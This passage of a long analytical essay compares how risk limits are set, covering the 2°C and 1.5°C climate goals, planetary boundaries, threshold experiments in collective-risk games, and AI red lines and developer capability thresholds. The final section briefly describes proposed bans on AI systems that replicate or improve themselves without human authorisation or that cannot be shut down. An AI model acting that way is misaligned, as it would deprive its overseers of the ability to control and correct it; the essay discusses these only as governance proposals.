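Pielke goes further and argues that the limit has lost even its original basis. He repeats WBGU's calculation with a newer IPCC estimate, that the last warm period was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. He adds WBGU's half degree to 0.5°C and concludes that the limit should be 1°C. However, 0.5°C is only the bottom of the IPCC's range. The middle gives a limit of 1.5°C, and the top gives 2°C again. The method therefore allows any limit from 1 to 2°C, and the update does not show that 1°C is the right one.

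Most defenders of the 2°C limit do not claim that it marks the edge of a catastrophe. *Reviewing 2C target* (2013) reports that supporters accept it is, to some extent, a crude translation of the aim of avoiding danger. In *Three views of two degrees*, Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) write that the limit can be understood as the boundary of a catastrophe, the best balance of costs and benefits, or a focal point. A focal point is a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same, as when two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place both go to a well-known landmark. Jaeger and Jaeger prefer this third view, under which the number's odd history does little harm as long as enough governments use it.

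Richard Betts, a scientist at Britain's Met Office, compares 2°C to a speed limit. The danger of a given speed depends on the road, the car and the driver, but a separate limit for each would be unworkable. The comparison is helpful, except that the temperature limit isn't enforced. A driver who exceeds a speed limit can lose his licence, and an American state whose air exceeds the soot limit has to write a clean-up plan. No penalty or compulsory measure takes effect when the world passes 1.5 or 2°C. Each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions, and the Paris Agreement has no way to punish a country that does too little.

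The shared goal's effect is hard to measure. The environmental group AirClim credited it with influencing targets in the European Union, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and several other countries. When governments met in Paris, forecasters expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their latest plans. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for some of the improvement, but governments that took the goal seriously helped lower their prices.

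The evidence favours keeping a temperature goal, as long as nobody mistakes it for a safe level of warming. Pielke would replace it with a target of using no fossil fuels for energy, which is easier to turn into instructions for a power company. But a government would still have to set a deadline, which depends on how much warming it will accept.

### Overshoot and drift

According to Copernicus, the EU's climate service, 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, at 1.6°C. The next year was slightly cooler, at 1.47°C, but the average for 2023 to 2025 was still above 1.5°C. Copernicus put long-term warming at about 1.4°C and expected it to reach 1.5°C by around the end of this decade. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated that from the start of 2026 the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes of CO2 and still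 have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. By the end of 2026, about three years' worth of emissions will be left.

Officials now treat overshooting 1.5°C as unavoidable. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in October 2025 that the world had failed to prevent it, and the UN Environment Programme reached the same conclusion the next month. Both still want temperatures to return to 1.5°C later.

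The legal standing of 1.5°C has grown stronger. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that it had become the primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement, because governments had committed themselves to it in later decisions, including at Glasgow in 2021. The court said countries must exercise stringent care in preparing their climate plans, which together must be capable of achieving the goal. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the court was interpreting a treaty that is, and lawyers can cite its reasoning in national courts. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but the court had also found that countries have duties under general international law to prevent climate harm.

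Whether the limit has drifted depends on which part one examines. Governments publicly tightened the headline number after a review they had promised in advance. Rijsberman and Swart recommended periodic reviews of this kind in 1990, and the American workplace limits never had one. The emissions associated with each temperature have also fallen as estimates improved, as they should.

The 1.5°C limit has also loosened to let warming exceed it temporarily. The island states that campaigned for it wanted warming to stop there. Modellers then found few plausible ways to do that, and increasingly described futures in which warming passes 1.5°C and comes back down by 2100. The IPCC's strictest group of scenarios allows an overshoot of up to about 0.1°C, and the next group allows up to 0.3°C. In 2023 governments also referred to limiting warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot".

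A researcher writing for Skeptical Science, who studied earlier changes in climate targets with Nils Markusson, similarly found that each new framing of the target created new hopes for some future technology, such as widespread nuclear power or carbon capture. The hope now is for machines and forests that remove CO2 on a vast scale.

The modellers published their assumptions, and the meaning of the limit changed without any concealment. The change was still drift, because governments openly chose 1.5°C but have never decided how far above it the temperature may go, or for how long.

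## How the planetary boundaries were placed

Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on nine kinds of human pressure on the Earth, including carbon dioxide in the air, fertiliser on fields and the loss of species. Johan Rockström, founder of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and 28 other scientists introduced them in 2009. They used the conditions people have long lived with as their benchmark, as the German council did when it worked out a limit on warming in 1995. They found that three boundaries had been crossed, and the count is seven in the latest assessments. Most of the pressures have grown since 2009, but the higher count comes almost entirely from changes in what scientists measure and where they put the limits.

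### Putting the limit at the safe end of a range

Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, started from the Holocene, the last 10,000 years or so, when a fairly stable climate let people develop farming and cities. They looked for processes that could push the planet out of that state and settled on nine. For seven of these, they chose a measured quantity, estimated the range in which dangerous change might begin, and put the boundary at the safe end of that range. They thought the other two, chemical pollution and airborne particles, also needed limits but could not suggest any.

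Rockström and colleagues wrote that natural thresholds exist whatever people prefer, whereas boundaries are "human-determined values" set at some distance from danger. They listed the value judgements involved, such as which changes are unacceptable and how close to the danger people are willing to go. They also had to decide how far ahead to look, and considered only changes that could start within an "ethical time horizon" short enough for today's decisions to matter but long enough to protect many generations.

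The group also set each boundary on the assumption that people had not crossed any of the others, which by its own count was already untrue. Clearing forests, for example, leaves fewer trees to absorb carbon dioxide, so emissions that would be safe on a well-forested planet may now be too high. The boundaries may therefore be too lenient by an unknown amount.

### Carbon dioxide and the ice sheets

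The CO2 limit of 350 parts per million has the clearest reasoning behind it. Over the past 65 million years, the planet was largely free of ice until CO2 fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. Some of the large ice sheets might therefore eventually disappear if CO2 stayed between 350 and 550, and the group chose the bottom of that range.

It also argued that climate models might seriously underestimate long-term warming. The models included fast responses, such as changes in clouds and sea ice, and projected about 3°C of warming for each doubling of CO2. Adding slow responses, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, raised the estimate to about 6°C. Since each doubling adds the same amount, the eventual warming is

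warming = warming per doubling × log₂(CO2 ÷ 280)

where 280 parts per million is the pre-industrial level.

| CO2 (parts per million) | Eventual warming at 3°C per doubling | Eventual warming at 6°C per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.0°C | 1.9°C |
| 450 | 2.1°C | 4.1°C |
| 550 | 2.9°C | 5.8°C |

On the higher estimate, even 350 would eventually bring nearly 2°C of warming, though the slow responses could take centuries or longer.

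This argument is open to doubt. An existing ice sheet can survive in a climate too warm for a new one to form, so melting it may take more CO2 than the ancient record suggests. The 6°C estimate came from a 2008 paper led by the climate scientist James Hansen, a member of the group, and the group acknowledged that the boundary's position was under debate. But the argument is about a specific harm, and better evidence on ice sheets could move the number up or down. The group also did not ask whether the limit was achievable, even though the air already contained 387 parts per million of CO2.

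The climate boundary also limits radiative forcing, the extra energy that human activity traps in the climate system, to 1 watt per square metre. In 2009 this limit and the CO2 limit were roughly equivalent, because the cooling effect of air pollution happened to cancel the warming effect of methane and other gases. The group warned that this balance could change, and it has. Globaïa's *A living field guide to a straining Earth* (2026), a companion to the latest assessment, puts CO2 at 426 parts per million, below the "high-risk line" of 450 that marks the upper end of the range. It puts forcing at 3.1 watts per square metre, more than twice the high-risk line of 1.5.

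### Limits with no known global threshold

The boundary for nitrogen was much harder to place. Farmers and factories convert nitrogen gas from the air into reactive forms, mainly for fertiliser, and much of this ends up polluting water. Lakes can switch abruptly from clear to murky when they receive too much, but nobody knew of a level at which the whole planet would change similarly. The group proposed limiting the conversion to about 35 million tonnes a year and called this "a first guess only".

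The text of the 2009 paper describes the first nitrogen limit, 35 million tonnes, as about a quarter of what people were then converting. A table in the same paper describes it as about a quarter of what land ecosystems convert naturally. Both could be true, because the two amounts were similar, but neither explains why a quarter would be safe and a half would not. The limit was therefore close to arbitrary, even though plenty of evidence showed that nitrogen pollution does harm.

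For the loss of species, the group cared about what living things do, such as storing carbon and helping ecosystems recover from shocks. It had no global measure of that, so it used the extinction rate as a stand-in. In the fossil record, between 0.1 and 1 species per million died out each year. The group set the boundary at 10 per million, with a zone of uncertainty up to 100. For the world's 11,000 or so bird species, a rate of 10 would mean losing one about every nine years, compared with one every 90 years or more in the fossil record. The group admitted that a simple count misses a lot, because losing corals or top predators does far more damage than losing most other species.

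The group did not always base a limit on a natural threshold, even when one was proven. Industrial chemicals and clouds that form in extreme cold caused the Antarctic ozone hole, a textbook example of such a threshold. But the group set its ozone limit, a loss of less than 5%, for regions outside the poles, where it saw no clear threshold. It chose these regions mainly because a thinner ozone layer there would affect far more people and ecosystems.

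The limit for phosphorus, another fertiliser, did start from a suspected threshold. Modelling suggested that an inflow to the sea only 20% above the natural rate could have caused past episodes in which the ocean lost much of its oxygen. The group still allowed about ten times the natural inflow, slightly more than the eight or nine times that people were already causing. It reasoned that phosphorus accumulates so slowly that a global episode was over 1,000 years away. In its model, ten times the natural inflow for 1,000 years would raise the oxygen-starved share of the ocean from 14% to 22%.

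### How three crossed boundaries became seven

The framework's scientists published major revisions in 2015 and 2023, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) has published a yearly assessment since 2024. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*, the number of boundaries crossed rose to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. The table compares the original limits with those in *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025). Nitrogen and phosphorus share one boundary.

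| Process | Limit in 2009 | Limit in 2025 | Reading in 2025 | Counted as crossed since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | CO2 at 350 parts per million | The same | 423 | 2009 |
| Living things | 10 extinctions per million species a year | The same, plus human use of 10% of plant growth | 100 to 1,000; 30% | 2009 |
| Nitrogen | 35 million tonnes a year | 62 million tonnes a year | 165 | 2009 |
| Phosphorus | 10 times the natural flow to the sea | 6.2 million tonnes a year on cropland | 18.2 | 2015 |
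| Land | At most 15% under crops | At least 75% of original forest | 59% | 2015 |
| Fresh water | 4,000 cubic kilometres consumed a year | Disturbed river flow or soil moisture on 12 to 13% of land | About 22% for each | 2023 |
| Synthetic substances | None | No release without adequate safety testing | No number, judged crossed | 2023 |
| Ocean acidity (aragonite saturation) | At least 2.75 | At least 2.86 | 2.84 | 2025 |

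The land boundary went from safe to crossed in 2015 because scientists switched from measuring cropland, which covered about 12% of ice-free land, to measuring how much forest was left. The freshwater boundary changed in a similar way. In 2009 it was based on water consumption, which was about 2,600 cubic kilometres a year, well below the limit. The 2023 revision instead measured the share of the world's land with river flows or soil moisture outside the usual pre-industrial range.

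Synthetic substances had no limit in 2009. The later limit of zero releases of untested substances is a rule about how companies and regulators should behave, not an estimate of how much pollution the Earth can withstand.

Ocean acidification is a closer case. As seawater becomes more acidic, it holds less of the material that corals and many shellfish use to build their skeletons and shells. Scientists track this with the saturation of aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. The 2009 limit was a minimum of 2.75, or 80% of a pre-industrial value of 3.44. The 2025 limit of 2.86 would match the same 80% rule if the pre-industrial value was about 3.57. The 2025 reading of 2.84 is below the new limit but above the old one, which is now the high-risk line.

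If scientists applied the 2009 limits to recent readings, they would probably still count three crossed boundaries. The result for fresh water is the least certain, because estimates of global consumption vary widely.

Environmental conditions did worsen in the meantime, as CO2 rose by almost 40 parts per million and the ocean became more acidic. Many of the new measures are also better than the old ones. A limit on cropland, for example, does not restrict clearing forest for pasture. But the rising count is a poor guide to when the limits were crossed. One measure added in 2023 is the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent, and Globaïa notes that humanity has been over that limit since the late 1800s.

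One revision loosened the nitrogen limit from 35 to 62 million tonnes, a figure based on how much nitrogen pollution water can take. Another lowered the top of the CO2 range from 550 to 450 parts per million, which makes the same concentration look more dangerous. At 426 parts per million, CO2 is about three-quarters of the way through the current range but only about two-fifths of the way through the original one. The scientists published these changes, so they are not drift, but the headline count does not show them.

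The 2026 assessment, published on 21 September, again found that seven of the nine boundaries had been crossed. *Planetary Health Check 2026* (idw, 2026), which carries PIK's press release, reports that all seven are further beyond their limits than ever. For synthetic substances, that has to be a judgement based on growing production and waste, because they have no overall number to compare. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate, living things, nutrients and synthetic substances as the boundaries in the high-risk zone.

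Ozone and airborne particles are still within their limits and have improved over the past decade, though Sangomla reports that the ozone layer's recovery has slowed. The global limit for particles applies to the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, because an imbalance can shift rainfall. The reading would be zero if both hemispheres were heavily but equally polluted. A separate reading for South Asia, where haze is weakening the monsoon, is 0.32, above a proposed regional limit of 0.25.

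### How harm to people led to 1°C

A stable planet can still be dangerous for many of the people on it. In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023), Rockström, Joyeeta Gupta and colleagues therefore estimated two limits for each of eight quantities, one to keep the Earth system stable and one to protect people from significant harm, and adopted the stricter limit.

The researchers first set the climate limit at 1.5°C, the stricter of the two temperatures in the Paris Agreement. But they estimated that this much warming would expose about 200 million people to unprecedented temperatures and 500 million to long-term sea-level rise. Wealthier people might be able to protect themselves, but the most vulnerable could not. The researchers judged this too much harm and lowered the limit to 1°C.

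These estimates are a good reason to want less than 1.5°C of warming, but they do not show that the limit should be 1°C. Some people would suffer serious harm at 1°C too, and fewer would at 0.8°C. The researchers had to decide how many people could face how much harm before it counted as significant. Their limit does, however, make clear whom it is meant to protect, unlike the 350 ppm limit for CO2.

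Long-term warming is already about 1.4°C, so 1°C can no longer serve as a limit to stay below. It could still guide decisions about how far to cool the planet later, or how much help to give people already suffering. The researchers found that the world had crossed seven of their eight limits.

### Is there anything at the boundary?

In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013), Barry Brook, Erle Ellis and colleagues argued that life on land probably has no global tipping point. For the whole planet to change abruptly, the same pressure would have to act in much the same way everywhere, or the continents would have to be so closely connected that a collapse on one spread to the others. But clearing forest in Borneo has little direct effect on grassland in Kenya. Many local changes, even sudden ones, should therefore add up to fairly smooth global change.

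The 2009 paper had already conceded much of this. It called a global threshold for land use "unlikely", said nobody knew whether nitrogen had one, and expected thresholds for species loss to be local or regional. The group justified global limits by arguing that many local collapses could together become a global problem or weaken the planet's ability to withstand climate change. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish where the limits should be set.

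The dispute was sharpest over species loss. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity: Implausible Science, Pernicious Policies* (2018), the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that there was no evidence of a global threshold and that the idea of a "safe operating space" was vague and encouraged harmful policies. Pimm's criticism was awkward because the 2009 paper had cited his work for its benchmark of the natural extinction rate.

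Rockström, Katherine Richardson and colleagues replied in *Planetary Boundaries: Separating Fact from Fiction* (2018) that the critics had misunderstood the framework. Boundaries are not tipping points, they said, but precautionary limits that leave some distance from danger. The critics titled their response *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary, and the Boundary Is Undefined?*

The reply is correct about what the framework says, and the 2009 paper had made the same distinction. It works well for CO2, where the group could point to a danger and explain how far the limit was from it, but it is much weaker for extinctions. Precaution is a reason to choose a stricter limit when in doubt, but it cannot show that a limit of ten times the natural rate is strict enough. Toxicologists set their limits far below a dose with no visible harm, whereas the group had no evidence that ten times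 the natural extinction rate was harmless.

The framework's supporters have also helped cause the misunderstanding that crossing a boundary brings sudden, drastic change. The glossary in Sakschewski and colleagues defines planetary boundaries as "the thresholds that keep life on Earth within a safe operating zone". The Stockholm Resilience Centre says that the effects of crossing a boundary may not be immediate or drastic, but adds in the same sentence that together the boundaries "mark a critical threshold".

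### A licence to pollute up to the line

William Schlesinger, an American biogeochemist, raised a different worry in *Thresholds risk prolonged degradation* (2009), a commentary published alongside the original proposal. He warned that governments using thresholds to manage the environment may let slow, widespread damage continue as long as the total stays under the limit.

The phosphorus limit supports his argument. The group knew that phosphorus was already causing abrupt damage in lakes and coastal seas, yet it set the limit slightly above the amount people were already adding. The 2009 paper said that freshwater consumption was below its limit, which left "some room for maneuvering", but the group expected food production to use up most of that room.

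The 2015 revision largely fixed the problem with the phosphorus boundary by adding a limit meant to protect lakes and rivers, which people now exceed almost threefold. For the seven boundaries already crossed, the limits are a reason to cut back, so the implied permission to cause harm up to the limit has little practical effect. It would matter more for a limit that people had not yet reached. One remedy is to require people to keep reducing harm even below the limit, as Britain's safety regulator does for workplace risks. The planetary boundaries have no such rule, and because they are not law, nobody could enforce one.

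### Who chose the risk

In *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (2020), the political scientists Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim objected that a small group of experts, mostly from rich countries, had decided what was safe for everyone. The 2009 paper supports their objection. Its 29 authors all worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or Australia. They wrote that a boundary's position depends on how much risk "the global community" will take, but they had no way of asking it, so they used their own judgement.

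The 2009 paper describes the framework as offering no "roadmap" and leaving societies free to choose how to stay within the limits. That leaves open the hardest political question, which is who has to cut back. Shared equally, the nitrogen limit of 62 million tonnes would come to about 7.5 kilograms per person a year, compared with about 20 kilograms at present. A country whose farmers have too little fertiliser would want that question settled before it agreed to any global total. At the UN's 2012 conference on sustainable development in Rio, governments left planetary boundaries out of their final declaration, partly because some poorer countries feared the idea would hold back their development.

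The "safe and just" version was partly a response to this kind of criticism. Its researchers came from a wider range of countries and considered who would be harmed. But experts still chose the numbers, including how much harm to poor people counts as significant.

The objection affects how governments should use the boundaries, but it does not make the research wrong, and scientists can reasonably propose a limit when nobody else has. The boundaries already inform environmental plans in the EU, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre. The planetary boundary papers give ranges, as did the expert advice behind the American soot limit. A government could choose a number within a range and explain publicly how much risk it was accepting. For nitrogen and extinctions, it would also have to explain why it trusted the range.

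## Whether a known threshold helps parties to cooperate

A limit on a shared danger achieves little unless most of those who cause the danger keep to it, but each usually saves money by leaving the effort to the others. Economists and psychologists have used simple games to study whether a known threshold makes people more willing to cooperate. The threshold helps a lot when people know almost exactly where disaster begins and expect to lose heavily by passing that point, but few real limits meet both conditions.

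### Why a conventional line can hold

Some defenders of the 2°C limit value it as a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It applies even to enemies in war, who can keep to "no poison gas" more easily than to "only a little", because "a little" has no clear limit.

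Driving on the right works in a similar way. The choice of side is arbitrary, but once everyone else drives on the right, no driver gains by switching. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so drivers face the *coordination problem* of settling on the same one.

Cutting pollution is usually a *free-rider problem* instead. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does better by polluting, whatever the others do. A focal point does little to help, because every government may know that the limit is 2°C and still prefer that the others make the cuts. But if crossing a known threshold is certain to cause a catastrophe, the free-rider problem can become a coordination problem.

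### A game with ten players

Suppose ten players can pay into a common fund, and each loses €15 if the fund falls short of €100. If everyone else pays €10, a player who pays less than €10 saves at most €10 but loses €15, so nobody gains by paying less.

Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player would fill the fund alone. The players therefore have to trust one another, but they all prefer the outcome in which everyone pays, and €10 each is an obvious way to split the total.

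If the players instead know only that the threshold is somewhere between €90 and €110, with every value equally likely, each must pay €11 to be safe. A player who then holds back €1 raises the risk of disaster by only 1 in 20, which costs that player 75 cents on average, so holding back leaves the player better off. The same is true of the next euro, and since everyone can reason this way, contributions fall to nothing.

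| Threshold | Safe payment per player | Added risk if one player holds back €1 | Average cost to that player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly €100 | €10 | 100% | €15 |
| €95–105 | €10.50 | 10% | €1.50 |
| €90–110 | €11 | 5% | €0.75 |
| €80–120 | €12 | 2.5% | €0.38 |

Cooperation breaks down once the range of possible thresholds is wider than €15, the loss divided by the cost of one unit of effort. The group would still do better by paying for complete safety, because each of the ten players loses 75 cents for every euro saved, a total of €7.50.

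Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold were exactly €100, a player who held back €1 would still lose €15 on average.

### How likely the loss must be

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard laboratory version in 2008. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members put €0, €2 or €4 towards a group target of €120, which would pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group missed the target, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the version they played.

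Only about half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later repeated that version of the experiment. Nearly all the groups failed at the lower risks. If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player kept €20 for certain, compared with an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90% if nobody paid. Failing was therefore reasonable at 10% but a bad mistake for everyone at 90%, and about half of the groups made that mistake even though they knew exactly where the threshold was.

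Communication seems to help groups reach a known target. In later versions of the experiment with the same target, players could propose a group total and make a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution. All the groups reached the target in one such experiment, and nine out of ten did in another. But those players were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money if they failed, whereas earlier players faced a 90% chance of losing all of it, so communication may not explain the whole improvement. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that messages between players improved results, but did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

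### How precisely people must know the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested where cooperation breaks down. In 2012 they had found that cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain but was unaffected by uncertainty about the damage. The new experiment put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

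An expensive chip cost its buyer a net €0.95, because €0.05 came back. Dividing €15 by €0.95 gives 15.8, so cooperation should hold when the range is 10 chips and fail when it is 20.

| Threshold (chips) | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
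| 140–160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

There were only ten groups for each range, but the break is sharp and comes where the theory predicted. Some players still contributed when the range was wide. Most of those facing 100–200 bought either no chips or ten, the number available at the low price. Ten people who each buy ten chips reach only 100, the bottom of the range, so their effort is visible but gives them no protection from the loss.

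Barrett and Dannenberg compared this with the planetary boundary for CO2, where the danger might begin anywhere from 350 to 550 parts per million. Countries could agree that 350 was best for all of them and still go past 550.

### Warnings and higher targets

The students in that experiment chose once, whereas governments watch one another for decades. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore used a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

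| What players knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 61% |

Uncertainty harmed cooperation less than in the single-round game, perhaps because players could respond to one another. The improvement from 42% to 61% is encouraging, but with ten groups in each condition, it could be due to chance.

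Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning paid the $132, or $22 each, that would have guaranteed safety. Hurlstone and colleagues regard this as a worrying failure of precaution, but the incentives explain much of it. For a player who would have $18 left after paying $22, keeping one more dollar raised the risk by 1 in 24, an average loss of about 70 cents. Because that loss was less than the dollar kept, the range was still slightly too wide for full safety to be in each player's interest.

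For the same reason, there is probably no general answer to how precise the science must be. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest narrowing the uncertainty to between 10 and 30% of the threshold. However, their narrow range extended 10% either side of the middle, and the 145–155 range only about 3%. The precision needed depends on how the width of the range compares with the size of the loss and the cost of avoiding it. If the catastrophe were worse or precautions were cheaper, people could cooperate despite a vaguer threshold.

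The three researchers then tested a more demanding target. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played online in groups of five, starting with 40 tokens each. All 25 groups that knew the threshold was 100 tokens reached it, but only 64% of the groups that knew it was 150 did. Among groups that knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 28% collected 150.

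Knowing the threshold was not enough when it was higher, because cooperating was a worse bet. A player who paid a fair share of 30 tokens would keep 10 if the group succeeded and 1 if it failed, while a player who paid nothing would keep 4 if the group failed. For paying to be worthwhile, someone who had to commit at the start would need to think there was at least a one-in-three chance that the others would pay too, compared with one in nine at the lower threshold.

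A late warning did not solve this. Some groups expected a threshold between 50 and 150 and learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. They paid much more in the second half, but only 36% of them reached 150.

People's behaviour in these experiments appears fairly stable over time. Vriens and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated a 28-day experiment after Covid-19 to see whether living through a real collective danger had changed how people played. Contributions and the chance of reaching the threshold were about the same as before.

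### What the games leave out

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, points out that these experiments simplify a great deal. Players stood to lose perhaps €15 or €20, which the experimenters had given them, and they had no voters or shareholders to answer to. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say how a range of 100 tokens compares with the real uncertainty about the climate.

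Most players also started with the same amount, so an equal split was the obvious choice. Countries and companies differ in wealth and in how much they have contributed to the problem. In one experiment with rich and poor players, the software made the poor players pay all the contributions for three rounds, and the rich players continued to give less once they could choose. Groups did much better when the rich players could pledge to make up the difference later.

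The largest simplification is probably that the experimenter announced the threshold, or at least its range and the odds, and everyone believed it. Groups tend to do worse when they do not know the odds, which is the usual situation outside a laboratory. Someone also has to pay for the research that would narrow the range. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled players who could buy knowledge of the threshold. Cheap information made groups more successful, especially when buyers shared it, but expensive information made them less successful. A player should never pay more for the information than the cost of contributing, since it can only improve the decision about whether to contribute.

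The same model included sources that spread false information. These sources did the most harm when they had many connections, and players who paid for the truth limited how far the false information spread. The laboratory games included no lobbyists, but the ten-player example suggests how lobbyists might succeed. An industry that opposed a limit could make it profitable for players to hold back by persuading them that the threshold was between €90 and €110, instead of between €95 and €105, without having to convince anyone that the danger was imaginary.

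### When nothing happens at the line

A limit set by convention lacks the deterrent that sustained cooperation in the laboratory. No sudden catastrophe is known to begin at exactly 2°C, so a government that lets warming go slightly further saves money and suffers only a little more harm. Calling the limit a threshold may still help, since Barrett and Dannenberg found in another experiment that people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none. But the parties would have to create most of the deterrent themselves.

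The penalty need not be huge. In the game with a range of €90–110, a player who holds back €1 gains 25 cents on balance, so a fine above 25 cents would remove the temptation. If the others noticed only half of all shortfalls, the fine would have to exceed 50 cents. If harm instead increased smoothly and each missing euro cost every player 15 cents, the fine would have to exceed 85 cents even with perfect detection. It would have to be larger still if a business that broke the limit could also take its rivals' customers.

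Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing markets, so it made sense for each remaining country to join.

A conventional number is useful for this kind of enforcement even if it corresponds to nothing in nature. Imposing a penalty uses up money and goodwill, so each party will hesitate unless it expects the others to act too. With a clear limit, they all know when to act, whereas if they have only promised to be "reasonable", each must judge for itself whether anyone has broken the promise. The limit has to apply to something that each party does and that the others can check. A global temperature does not qualify, because no country crosses 2°C by itself. AI companies that propose common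 limits would have to let rivals or inspectors see what their models can do.

Penalties may also come too late. In the main experiments, contributions add up, so generous players can make up for a free rider. Flood control is different, because water comes in over the lowest part of the dyke however high the rest is. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* examines uncertain thresholds in such "weakest-link" problems. If one of ten competitors could cause the disaster alone by crossing a line, the restraint of the other nine would not prevent it. They would need to detect that competitor approaching the line early enough to stop it.

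## How AI red lines are written and how much risk they allow

Campaigners for limits on AI mostly propose bans, AI developers describe abilities that oblige them to add safeguards or stop work, and laws in two American states define a catastrophe by its number of victims or its cost. These limits usually make clear which harm or ability they cover, but hardly any state how probable the harm may be before it becomes intolerable. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strict a limit is.

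### Bans on uses and behaviours

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

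The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They endorse no particular line and want scientists and diplomats to settle the wording. Some of their examples would restrict how people use AI, such as by barring governments from letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or from using it for mass surveillance. Others would restrict what a system can do, such as by barring developers from building systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", or systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. The World Economic Forum (2025) also divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours.

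A government can obey a ban on a particular use of AI by not using it that way, however capable AI becomes. But to obey a ban on a particular behaviour by an AI model, a developer has to find out what the model can do, preferably before anyone else does.

Some of the examples are less absolute than the definition. Self-replication is allowed if a person authorises it. The example on hacking forbids the "uncontrolled release" of systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. An unchanged model could cross that line if defenders slowed down. The qualifications are sensible because a flat ban would rule out a lot of useful security research. But someone has to judge what counts as uncontrolled or significant, and the examples contain no numbers.

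The organisers justify red lines partly as the least that rival states could agree on. The same six dangers kept coming up at their workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is a focal-point argument, like the one for 2°C. It works well for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, where the permitted amount is zero, but less well for a ban on systems that "facilitate the development" of such weapons. A chemistry textbook does that a little, so someone still has to decide how much help is too much.

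### Abilities that oblige a developer to act

AI developers have tried to answer that question with capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. A typical policy describes a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before developing the model further or releasing it.

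The Global Call's organisers quote OpenAI's rule for models with a critical level of hacking ability, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet its own standard for that level. Such rules are not red lines by the organisers' own definition, because the company may resume work once it has met the condition, yet the organisers present them as red lines already in operation.

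Descriptions of AI red lines leave a lot to judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the amount of help with a biological weapon that should cause concern. The phrase identifies the right danger, but two evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show meaningful help.

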